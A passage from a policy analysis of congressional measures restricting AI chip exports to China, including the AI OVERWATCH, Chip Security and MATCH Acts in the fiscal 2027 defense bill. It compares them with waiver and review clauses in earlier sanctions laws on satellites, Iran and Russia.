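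On November 19, 2026, Mast used existing authority under ECRA to publish information on both the approvals and the much larger number of chips that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible chip-smuggling fronts to help make some of its sales. It called the release the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history.

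The disclosure quickly caused political trouble for the administration. AP's *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported on December 2 that Howard Lutnick would face senators' questions about the sales. But the approvals had ended in May, nearly six months before Mast published the records, and Nvidia had already stopped shipping H200s by November. By then, disclosure could do little about the licenses already granted, though it could discourage new ones.

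The AI OVERWATCH Act would have given the committees the same facts at least 30 days before each approval. In that time, Mast could have called the head of BIS to a hearing and asked how Tencent passed the military certification. Senators could have delayed nominations or threatened stricter legislation. An administration might drop a weak application to avoid such pressure, especially if the sale mattered more to Nvidia than to the president. In Khawam's view, the procedure would make the administration use political capital on every controversial sale.

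Notifying Congress would not necessarily make a sale public. The government posts notices of many major arms sales, but the chip notices would go only to two committees, and ECRA normally keeps license information confidential. A chair who supported the administration could leave the information confidential. However, Mast's June text lets a joint resolution name the buyer and give the number and specifications of the chips, so a member who had no chance of blocking a sale could still publicize it by introducing a resolution.

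A 30-day delay is short for a president determined to allow a sale, and much shorter than the months that Beijing's import controls added to the first H200 deliveries. The notice requirement would prevent only licenses that officials were unwilling to certify or that the White House did not think worth defending.

### The committee vote and the campaign against the bill

Mast and the other original sponsors, all Republicans, presented notice as ordinary oversight. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast promised Congress the same kind of review it has over arms sales. Some sponsors wanted much more. Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said in the same statement that the United States must "starve China of the compute they need to compete". Crawford would likely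 object to a compute deal negotiated by a president, however good the inspections were.

The bill met organized opposition in the week before the committee voted. Reuters reported that Sacks reposted a claim that former Obama and Biden staff and Republican opponents of Trump were using the bill to undermine the president's authority, and added "Correct". Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight."

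About a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks within two days. Khawam describes shared phrases and an identical typo in two posts, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had coordinated undisclosed paid political campaigns. Model Republic did not identify who had paid for these posts, if anyone had.

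Some of the posts falsely claimed that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. No member of Congress could approve a sale under the bill, and Jeffries could not block one without majorities in both chambers. Sacks's objection about presidential authority was stronger, because the bill would reduce the president's freedom to license chips. Whether that is a fault depends on how one judges the president's use of that freedom.

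Mast told Sacks that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s, but that he would advise the opposite. Mast also praised Trump for keeping Blackwell chips from China, which let him oppose the H200 sales without attacking the president. He accused Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell millions of chips to Chinese military companies. Huang had publicly opposed the bill, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the campaign against it, and the public evidence does not establish one.

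One person told Reuters before the vote that the campaign had improved the bill's chances. The 42–2 result on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present, is good evidence that the attacks failed to move Republicans on the committee, but weaker evidence of support for notice by itself. Gregory Meeks and other Democrats backed the bill after the committee added a two-year ban on sales to China and other adversaries, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). This appears to refer to the limits on restricted chips, which BIS could not change for at least 24 months. Many of those Democrats might not have supported a bill that only required the administration to tell Congress about a sale and wait.

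## The chip provisions of the fiscal 2027 defense bill

By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add a modified AI OVERWATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027. The modified act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licenses for weaker chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in data centers abroad. The leaders also agreed to include the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported AI chips are, and the MATCH Act, which would limit China's access to chipmaking machines.

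Negotiators had not released the final bill as of December 4, but Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote that it could come out that week. The terms are known from the Senate sponsor's summary of a July version, texts that House members filed in June, and press accounts of the agreement.

### How the measures got this far

In July, senior senators agreed to put all three bills into the managers' amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill offered by the senators in charge of it. A news item reposted in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) called the decision a big win for China hawks and reported that the new version shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months.

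The defense bill then stalled. On July 14, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's version, so the full Senate had apparently not passed one. The previous year, by contrast, the GAIN AI Act had gone into negotiations as part of a bill the Senate had passed.

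House members filed their own versions of the chip measures in June as amendments to the House defense bill, H.R. 8800, but the filings don't show whether the House adopted any of them. The House passed the bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill contains the SAVE America Act, a voter eligibility measure that most Democrats oppose. A defense bill normally needs some Democratic votes in the Senate, so negotiators may have to drop that measure before the chip provisions can pass.

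*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late September, the two companies were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the act's two lead sponsors in the Senate, pressed Trump to confirm that Nvidia's Jensen Huang would not be at the negotiating table. A similar campaign had helped remove the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Negotiators that year still kept a measure authorizing the administration to bar American investment in Chinese AI and advanced computing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Biotech, Investments Are on Track to Face New US Curbs* (2025). Unlike the GAIN AI Act, which would have limited the president's power, the investment measure expanded it.

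Nvidia's position weakened in November. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), Huang resigned as chief executive after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. According to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), the department's November rule on remote access was the first policy response to the scandal. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23.

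Opposition to the chip measures continued. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called for a defense bill without them, saying they would harm the industry (Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). His procedural objection to including them in a defense bill is weak, because Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) as part of one.

The leaders needed one last approval, from Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Scott gave it on December 3, exactly a year after news broke that negotiators had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the previous year's defense bill. Politico reported that this was the first time Scott had signaled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

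Shortly afterwards, Scott opened a televised hearing with Huang, who acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang had apparently stopped opposing such limits, at least in public. The scandal probably made it harder for Nvidia to oppose them, but it wasn't the only reason for the result, since senior senators had backed the measures four months earlier.

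### What changed from the standalone bills

The table compares three versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act. The first is the text Representative Brian Mast offered in June, as published by the House. It closely follows the standalone Senate bill, S. 4456, but adds a joint resolution to block licenses. The second is the July Senate version, as summarized in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office. The third is the December agreement, as Faisal described it.

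| Provision | Mast's text, June | Senate version, July | Reported agreement, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must deny every license | Banned | Banned |
| Length of the ban | No end date, but BIS may change the limits 24 months after a strategy report | 18 months | At least 18 months |
| What officials must certify for weaker chips | No support for China's military, and no harm to US supply, the US computing lead or national security | No harm to US supply or factory capacity, no breach of existing end-user or end-use controls, no unauthorized remote access | Not mentioned |
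| Review by Congress | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Certification before approval | 30 days |
| Power to block a license | Joint resolution | Not mentioned | Yes, form not described |
| General licenses | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not mentioned |
| Existing licenses | Canceled | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Freeze on new licenses until the strategy report | Yes | Report required, freeze not mentioned | Not mentioned |
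| Waiver | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The bill still seems to include some form of congressional veto. Because of *INS v. Chadha*, Congress would almost certainly have to pass a joint resolution during the reported "30-day window to block licences", and the president could veto it.

There is no public sign that license cancellation or the freeze survived, or that negotiators added a waiver. This is weak evidence that the bill lacks these provisions, because a sponsor can easily leave an awkward clause out of a press release. The evidence is a little stronger for cancellation, because ending every current license on the day of enactment would be the bill's most dramatic provision, and a sponsor would probably want to advertise it.

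The licenses BIS has already granted normally last four years, so they would outlast Trump's term unless the final bill includes the cancellation clause. Without the clause, Nvidia could resume H200 shipments under its existing licenses, and the 30-day review would apply only to new ones. If the clause is included, every sale would need a new license, which BIS would have to send to Congress first.

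The certifications also look much easier to sign in the July version. The military certification in Mast's text would rule out sales to Tencent. According to Banks's summary, an official would certify only that the sale does not violate existing controls on end users. BIS has already approved sales to Tencent under those controls, so an official could presumably certify new ones.

Banks's summary also leaves out the strict test on America's lead in installed computing power. If the final bill follows the July version, the president would have much more freedom to allow H200 sales than under either standalone bill, though Congress would still get advance notice of each new license.

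A smaller provision in Mast's text would fix a weakness in the GAIN AI Act, which relied on BIS's own lists to define a country of concern. It names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add other countries that were under a US arms embargo in January 2026, but could not remove China.

### When the ban would end

It is unclear from the reports whether the ban would expire automatically after 18 months or continue until BIS changes the limits, which it could not do before then.

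Mast's text works the second way, but journalists have described this kind of provision as a temporary ban. Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that the bill Mast's committee approved in January would ban Blackwell sales "for at least two years". Faisal's phrase "at least 18 months" could mean the same kind of provision.

Banks's summary supports the opposite reading. It describes the act as affirming Trump's policy against selling the most advanced chips and extending it "for 18 months", which sounds like a ban with an end date. This reading seems more likely, but the summary comes from the sponsor's press release and may be imprecise.

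If the ban simply expired, BIS's own rules would apply. Under the January 2026 rule, a Blackwell chip would still face a presumption of denial, but BIS could grant a license anyway or raise the ceiling. The sale might also require certifications and 30 days' notice to Congress. Mast's text defines a restricted chip as a kind of covered chip, so a chip that stopped being restricted would still be subject to those requirements unless they expired too.

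If Trump signed the bill on December 31, 2026, and the 18 months began that day, the ban would end on June 30, 2028, leaving him almost seven months in office. The two-year period in S. 4456 would have left him 20 days at most. Cutting six months from the ban therefore gives Trump time to make a decision that would otherwise have gone to the next president.

This depends on when the 18 months start. If they start only when the Commerce Department sends Congress its strategy, as the two years in S. 4456 do, Commerce would have to send it before July 20, 2027, to leave Trump any time to act.

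Blackwell's age and the election calendar would also affect how Trump might use those months. By mid-2028, Blackwell would be more than three years old, about as old as the H200's chip family was when Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025. Officials could again argue that the United States was selling an older generation. But the ban would end about four months before a presidential election, when the other party could easily attack a decision to approve Blackwell sales.

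### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Unlike the standalone bills, the defense bill would restrict how Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed that language.

The House passed a separate bill on the subject, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. It would extend ECRA to the use of a controlled item over a network, so BIS could require a license for renting a chip as well as for shipping one. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses the same problem indirectly, through licenses for shipments, so it gives BIS little control over chips that a data center already owns.

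McCormick's language could help or hinder a compute deal, depending on its form. If it followed the Remote Access Security Act, it would give the executive a new power and let the president decide how strictly to use it. The president could then offer China rented computing power in return for inspections, and withdraw it quickly if China cheated. If the final text instead ordered BIS to deny Chinese companies access, the president could no longer offer rented computing power, which is one of the easiest forms of relief to reverse.

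Banks's July summary contains a weaker version. Before BIS licensed a less advanced chip, Commerce would have to certify that the sale would not help unauthorized parties gain remote access. The requirement would add little to what exporters already certify under the January rule.

Remote access matters more if the final bill keeps Mast's exemption for trusted American companies, which is like the one in the later GAIN AI bills. BIS would write the exemption's standards for remote access, so the executive branch would largely decide how much computing power trusted companies could rent to Chinese ones.

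### Is it the president's own policy?

The sponsors present the ban as support for Trump. Banks's office says the act "codifies President Trump's restrictions", and Banks spoke of reinforcing Trump's policy. FDD Action (2026) made the same argument when it endorsed the Senate bill in April.

This is a mostly fair description of current limits. Trump has not allowed Blackwell sales to China, and both the bill's ceiling and the July version's certifications closely follow his administration's January rule. Banks says the rule adopted the core principles of his GAIN AI Act.

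Officials can currently make an exception to these limits for a Blackwell chip, but the bill would forbid this. Under the rule, officials also rely on the exporter's word about its sales, but the bill would require the government to vouch to Congress for each license.

Mast's text also goes beyond Trump's policy, because its lower limits for newer chips would ban even a new chip with the H200's specifications.

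The larger problem is that Trump has kept changing the limits, as Lawfare's account of the H20 and H200 decisions shows. The sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act also claimed to be codifying his limits, days before he loosened them. A statute that fixes the limits as they stand on a particular day removes the discretion he used to set them.

Supporters have a good reason to want that. FDD Action quotes Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, as acknowledging that America's advantage in computing power may be "one to two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. If the lead is that large and depends on chips, a sudden change of policy could give away a great deal. The sponsors would be more accurate if they said that they agree with Trump's current decision but don't trust it to last.

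### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smugglers, but it could provide some of the tools for verifying a compute deal. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a full version in June, which the U.S. House of Representatives published. His version would require a "chip security mechanism" for data-center AI chips sent abroad, to show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China.

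The mechanism could take several forms:

- inspectors visit the buyer's data center and count the chips
- a reliable company, usually American, keeps continuous control of the chips and attests that none are missing
- software on or around the chip exchanges messages with a trusted server at a known place

The last method relies on the speed of light. The server sends a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. A signal can travel at most about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent no more than 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. In practice it is closer, because signals move more slowly through cables and computers need time to respond. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the method works well for showing that a chip is near a server,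 provided nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

It is much less effective at showing exactly where the chip is. To confirm that a chip was within 150 kilometers of the server, the server would have to receive the answer within one millisecond. Even then, the check could not identify the building, the user or the program running on the chip. A deal that allowed China to use chips only at certain data centers would also need servers in China and inspections.

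The Huizenga text would also let the Commerce Department verify the owner and location of any covered chip after export, and keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it. Under a compute deal, that register could provide a starting count of American chips in China.

The checks would also be due six months before an 18-month ban on Blackwells ended, if the ban began the day Trump signed the bill. Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report its plans, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. If Trump signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the checks would be due by the end of 2027 and the ban would end in mid-2028.

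The act would not provide a complete verification system. It covers exports of chips on BIS's control list and similar chips, so it would not count the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. A cap on China's total computing power would also require China's consent to inspect those chips. Commerce could not use the act to require a kill switch, which disables a chip outside an approved area, or any physical change to a chip for location checks. Without a kill switch, the chips would keep running even if inspectors found that China had broken a deal.

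Huizenga's is the only House text with a waiver, which would apply to the location checks but not the ban on sales. To use it, Commerce would have to determine that the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand.

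A president might want that waiver if China refused to accept tracked chips. Beijing cited security concerns when it told its companies not to buy the H20, and mandatory tracking would give it more reason for concern. But waiving the checks would remove the act's main benefit to a deal. Because Commerce can vary the mechanism by region and buyer, it could rely on visits to Chinese data centers rather than software.

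The text also suggests that export limits might be loosened in exchange for tracking. Commerce's report to Congress would have to include any recommendations for giving companies more flexibility in where they send tracked chips. Such a recommendation would not override the Blackwell ban, but it could help a president argue for ending it.

Nvidia has already begun to build some of this. On November 30 it announced that companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits.

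### Chipmaking machines as another form of relief

The MATCH Act concerns the equipment China would need to make more advanced chips itself. Faisal reports that it would restrict the sale and servicing of machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner countries would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones.

In a compute deal, selling China chipmaking machines would be a very different concession from selling it chips. A shipment of H200s adds a known amount of computing power, and the United States can stop the next shipment. A machine that prints chip patterns can add to China's production for years. American licenses don't cover the Chinese chips it would help make, so selling China more of these machines would make a cap on computing power harder to monitor.

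Servicing is easier to control. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and a factory's output gradually falls if its supplier stops providing them. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned servicing of restricted tools in China. Negotiators changed the bill to let ASML and other companies do this work with American permission. A president could offer China servicing licenses in return for limits on computing power, and revoke them if China broke the deal. Under the earlier version, that offer would have needed a new law.

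The softer terms also protect allied companies. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, which gives the Netherlands a reason to resist stricter rules.

Many members of Congress would still object to offering access to chipmaking machines in negotiations. The April text of H.R. 8170, an equipment bill, states that the United States should keep updating its controls so that companies making advanced chips in countries of concern do not use American and allied technology (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A June amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) repeats this language. The language has no legal force, but it describes a lasting policy of denying these companies the technology and does not suggest that the controls could be traded.

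### What Trump and Beijing might do

In mid-July the administration had not taken a public position on the three bills, although David Sacks had attacked Mast's version in January. By September, Nvidia and AMD evidently thought they could still win the administration over. Scott's approval settled the question among congressional leaders, but Faisal does not report any promise from Trump to sign.

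Trump can't veto the chip provisions without vetoing the whole defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and both chambers overrode him within days. His best chance to change the chip provisions is therefore before negotiators release the text, which is when the White House helped remove the GAIN AI Act. If the bill failed, supporters of the chip provisions would have little time to try again before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. After that, they would have to reintroduce the measures.

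Beijing objected as soon as the three measures joined the Senate package, as Chow (2026) reported on July 17 in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The complaint about supply chains fits the MATCH Act better than the ban on Blackwells. China has been holding up imports of H200s that Washington approved, so it can hardly claim that its companies depend on unrestricted imports of American chips. But its chip factories do depend on Dutch and Japanese machines and on the technicians who maintain them. If Beijing ever bargains over this package, it may want permission for those machines to be serviced more than another shipment of H200s.

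## Waiver and review clauses in earlier laws

To bargain over Blackwell chips, a president would need a way to set aside the ban on them, and no published version of the ban provides one. Many other laws do, through a waiver clause. These clauses differ in what the president must find before using them and in how much time must pass before relief takes effect.

The loosest common waiver clause requires the president to find that relief is in the "national interest". That phrase can cover jobs, trade or good relations with the other country, so a president who favors relief can nearly always make the finding. The test for waiving the ban on arms exports to countries that support terrorism is stricter. Khawam notes that the president must find a transaction "essential to the national security interests of the United States" and notify Congress. An older version, reproduced by GovInfo, required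 only that the export be "important to the national interests", but the waiver expired after 90 days unless Congress passed a law extending it.

Courts rarely second-guess a president's judgment about national security, so whether a law requires a waiver to be "in the interest of" or "essential to" national security matters mostly in politics. Timing can matter more, because some laws make the president notify Congress in advance and delay relief while Congress decides whether to object.

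### Satellites after Tiananmen

In June 1989 Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. Congress responded in *Public Law 101-246* (1990) by suspending arms sales to China, nuclear cooperation and the export of American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, among other things. The president could end a suspension by reporting either that China had made progress on political reform or that ending it was in the national interest. Congress set no waiting period and did not reserve a vote for itself on the president's decision.

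Presidents used the national-interest waiver freely. Kan (2003), in *China*, a history of satellite export policy written for Congress, counts 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects. George H. W. Bush issued three and Bill Clinton ten, seven of them in 1996. The first waiver, in December 1989, came before the 1990 act, so presidents used the act's waiver clause 12 times, for 19 projects.

The finding could be a single sentence. *Message to the Congress on Satellite Exports to China* (Clinton, 1996) reported that waiving the restrictions for the Chinasat project was in the national interest. *Message to the Congress on Trade With China* (Bush, 1992) covered six projects with one finding and attached a justification. The clause did not prevent or much delay relief when a president wanted the exports.

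A waiver did not guarantee a license, however, and presidents withheld licenses to pressure China. In April 1991 Bush refused to license American parts for a Chinese satellite, the Dongfanghong-3, over concerns about missile proliferation. A month later he imposed separate sanctions on China for sending missile technology to Pakistan, and these sanctions also blocked satellite launches. He lifted them in March 1992, after China agreed to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that limit missile exports. The Dongfanghong-3 was among the six projects he cleared that September.

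This bargain was an early version of a compute deal, with satellites in place of chips and missile exports in place of computing power. Clinton imposed new sanctions in August 1993, after finding that China had again sent missile equipment to Pakistan. He repeated the bargain in November 1994, when he lifted the sanctions in return for another pledge. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and the United States agreed to resume processing satellite licenses. Ten months later the State Department sanctioned a Chinese company for missile sales to Pakistan, which shut down satellite exports again.

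China did not keep its promises for long. Senator Jesse Helms wrote in 2001 that China had honored none of its pledges, while the State Department called the results mixed. None of the pledges provided for inspections, which a compute deal would need. But the president could grant relief soon after a promise and withdraw it soon after a breach, both without asking Congress.

### The 1999 satellite controls

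Congress cut back this freedom after the last of the 13 waivers caused a scandal. In February 1998 Clinton waived the ban for Chinasat-8, a satellite built by the American company Loral. The Justice Department was investigating whether Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, had illegally helped China understand why one of its rockets had exploded. That help could also have made Chinese missiles more reliable. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. The New York Times reported on the investigation in April, and in October Clinton signed a defense authorization act with new satellite rules that he said he "strongly opposed".

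Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* kept the "national interest" test for satellite waivers, although one senator had proposed changing it to "vital national security interest". But the law required the president to justify each new waiver on 13 subjects, from the satellite's militarily sensitive features to the number of jobs at stake in each state. At least 15 days before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, the president also had to certify to Congress that the export would not harm the American launch industry and would not "measurably improve" China's missile or launch capabilities.

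The same act moved all commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's list of weapons. The change applied to sales to every country, including allies. Licenses issued before March 15, 1999, stayed valid, much as existing H200 licenses would under the SAFE Chips Act.

Satellite exports to China then stopped. As of October 2003, Kan had recorded no new waiver. China made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none in the next three years. The new rules were only part of the reason. Worldwide commercial launches also fell, from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001, and the missile sanctions blocked exports from September 2001.

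The certification was not much of an obstacle. Clinton (1999), in *Message to the Congress on Certification of Satellite Fuels and Separation Systems*, certified equipment used to launch the Iridium communications satellites. Bush (2006), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Certifying Exports to the People's Republic of China*, certified a group of exports that included two million pounds of bulk graphite. The word "measurably" made certification easier because a president could concede a small benefit to China and still sign. The AI OVERWATCH Act's test for installed computing power has no such qualifier, which makes it harder to meet honestly.

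Congress took more than 14 years to loosen the 1999 controls. In 2001 one House committee voted to return control of most satellite exports to the Commerce Department, but another removed the proposal, and the full House never voted on it. By 2012 the executive branch was asking Congress to restore its authority. The Departments of Defense and State concluded in their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that the law put American manufacturers at a disadvantage while providing "no noticeable benefit to national security". President Obama signed the repeal on January 2, 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*.

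SpaceNews reported that the 2013 law, despite the repeal, kept an effective ban on satellite exports to China. Orrick's *Statute Authorizes Satellite Export Control Reform* (2013) found that the 1999 requirements would still apply to satellites after they moved to the Commerce list. The 2013 law also allows the president to waive the ban, but a waiver clause does little to weaken a ban when no president wants to use it. Kevin Wolf, who had signed the Commerce Department's satellite rules, described the result of the law as "effectively a complete embargo" in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2019). He knew of no one in government or industry who thought relaxing the prohibitions would serve national security.

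Chipmakers could cite the satellite law as a warning about lost sales. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 65 percent to as low as 30 percent, and that American companies lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. These figures come from a lobby group and cover years of weak demand, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* also concludes that the law helped foreign rivals.

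The satellite law is only partly comparable to the chip bans. Much of the damage it did came from controls on sales to friendly countries, whose companies began building satellites without American parts to avoid the rules. The chip bans target buyers tied to China and a few other countries, and no foreign company yet sells a close substitute for Blackwell. The satellite law is better evidence of how slowly Congress revises an export restriction, even when the Defense Department asks for the change.

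### The Iran nuclear agreement

In 2015 the United States and five other powers were negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. President Obama could grant most of that relief without a new law because the sanctions statutes allowed waivers. Congress wanted to review the whole agreement first, so it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which temporarily barred him from using those waivers. The Senate passed it 98 to 1, with only Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, voting against it.

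The act required Obama to send Congress the agreement with all its annexes, along with the Secretary of State's assessment of whether the United States could verify Iran's compliance. Congress had 30 days to review them, or 60 if they arrived between July 10 and September 7, the same dates the AI OVERWATCH Act uses. Negotiators finished on July 14 and Obama sent the agreement on July 19, so the review lasted until September 17.

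If both chambers had passed a joint resolution of disapproval, the act would have delayed relief for another 12 days while Obama considered the resolution. A veto would have added 10 days for Congress to attempt an override. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no such extensions, so BIS could issue a license while Congress was still trying to override a veto.

On September 10, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two short of the 60 they needed. Two more attempts, on September 15 and 17, each failed with 56 votes in favor and 42 against. The Senate never voted on the resolution itself, so Obama never had to veto it. The House voted 269 to 162 to reject a measure approving the agreement, but that vote had no legal effect.

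House Republicans also argued that the review period had not begun because Obama had not sent Congress confidential arrangements between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors would check compliance. A compute deal could cause the same dispute if China insisted on keeping inspection terms secret.

The act did not stop relief and probably did not delay it. The main relief was due only after inspectors confirmed that Iran had cut back its nuclear program, which they did on January 16, 2016, four months after the review ended. It is harder to tell whether the prospect of review changed the terms. American negotiators knew that Congress would read the agreement, but they had many other reasons to insist on strong inspections.

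Surviving the review did not protect the agreement from the next president either. The act required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued relief was proportionate and vital to American security. Trump declined to do so in October 2017, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Congress then had 60 days to restore sanctions through a fast-track procedure but did not. Trump restored them himself after leaving the agreement in May 2018. In a 2015 open letter, Cotton and 46 other Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that a future president could do this.

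### Russia and the Rusal vote

Section 216 of the 2017 Russia sanctions law requires a similar review of future decisions on Russia. Before easing major sanctions, the president must explain the decision to Congress and wait 30 days, or 60 in summer, or longer if Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval. Members of both parties wanted this check because they doubted Trump would keep the sanctions.

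The main test came over Rusal, a Russian aluminum producer. The Treasury Department had sanctioned Rusal, its parent company En+ and a related power company in April 2018 because the oligarch Oleg Deripaska controlled them. According to Treanor's *Senate Rejects Resolution to Block the Lifting of Sanctions Against Russian Companies*, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said the companies themselves had done nothing illegal. Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to less than 45 percent and to accept limits on his control. On December 19 the administration told Congress that it planned to lift the sanctions.

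The holidays and the start of a new Congress took up half the review period before Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, introduced a resolution of disapproval on January 4, 2019. He complained in the Congressional Record (2019) that the timing had shortened an already tight schedule. He also questioned whether Treasury could monitor and enforce the agreement with Deripaska, a question that any compute deal would also face.

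Schumer got a vote under Section 216. LegiScan's *US SJR2* (2019) shows that the Senate used the section's procedure on January 15 to take the resolution away from the Banking Committee. The Associated Press (2019) reported that 57 senators, including 11 Republicans, voted the next day to move the resolution forward, three short of the required 60. The House passed its own version 362 to 53 on January 17, but a member complained in the debate, published by GovInfo, that Treasury had already decided to go ahead. Treasury lifted the sanctions on January 27.

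The procedure could bring a resolution to the Senate floor, but it did not prevent a filibuster. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as first introduced, used the stronger procedure from arms export law, which limits debate. Under those rules, 57 votes would have been enough to pass the Rusal resolution. Trump could still have vetoed it, and an override would have required 66 of the 99 senators who voted.

Section 216 delayed relief for Rusal by a little over five weeks and made the administration defend its decision in public, but it did not change the terms after the notice went to Congress. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Mnuchin had negotiated concessions before agreeing to lift the sanctions. The prospect of congressional review may have encouraged him to ask for more, though Treasury would have needed some change in Deripaska's control to justify the decision anyway.

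### Should the chip bans have a waiver?

The table compares the routes to relief in these laws and in the standalone chip bills.

| Law or bill | How the executive can grant relief | Minimum wait | Extra time for a veto override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen sanctions, 1990 | National-interest finding | None | No |
| Satellite provisions, fiscal 1999 | Detailed waiver for launches, and a certification for missile technology | 15 days for missile technology | No |
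| Iran review act, 2015 | Waivers in older sanctions laws, after review | 30 or 60 days | Yes |
| Russia sanctions law, section 216 | Report to Congress, then review | 30 or 60 days | Yes |
| S. 4456, covered chips | Four certifications, after the initial freeze | 30 or 60 days | No |
| S. 4456, restricted chips | Change the limits | 24 months after the strategy report | No |
| SAFE Chips Act | Change the limits | 30 months | No |

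Khawam defends the constitutionality of a mandatory ban by citing the terrorism provision in arms export law and the 1999 satellite law. Both are good precedents for Congress restricting exports by statute. But the terrorism provision has a waiver, and the 1999 law left the Tiananmen waiver in place, so the chip bans would leave the president less discretion than either law does.

Supporters of the bans have a good reason to leave out a waiver. Khawam thinks an emergency waiver for exports to adversaries would serve only to get around Congress. The satellite record suggests that a national-interest waiver would be just as easy to use. The Trump administration could copy David Sacks's case for selling chips into a finding on the day the ban took effect, and would then need little more than a letter to comply.

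A negotiator would also need a waiver to deliver what the United States had promised. Under the Iran review act, opponents needed the votes to block relief, so 42 senators were enough to protect the agreement. If the sanctions laws had contained no waivers, Obama would have needed a new statute, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, 18 more than he had. A president negotiating a compute deal under a ban without a waiver would also need a new statute, and Chinese officials could reasonably doubt an American promise that depended on a future act of Congress.

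A strict ban could still help in the negotiations. The president could tell China that Congress would approve only a deal with very strong inspections, and the next president would find it harder to cancel relief written into a statute than the waivers given to Iran. However, the ban would help in these ways only if China believed that Congress might vote for relief. China has little reason to believe that, since Congress kept the ban on satellite exports to China even when it freed satellite sales to almost everyone else.

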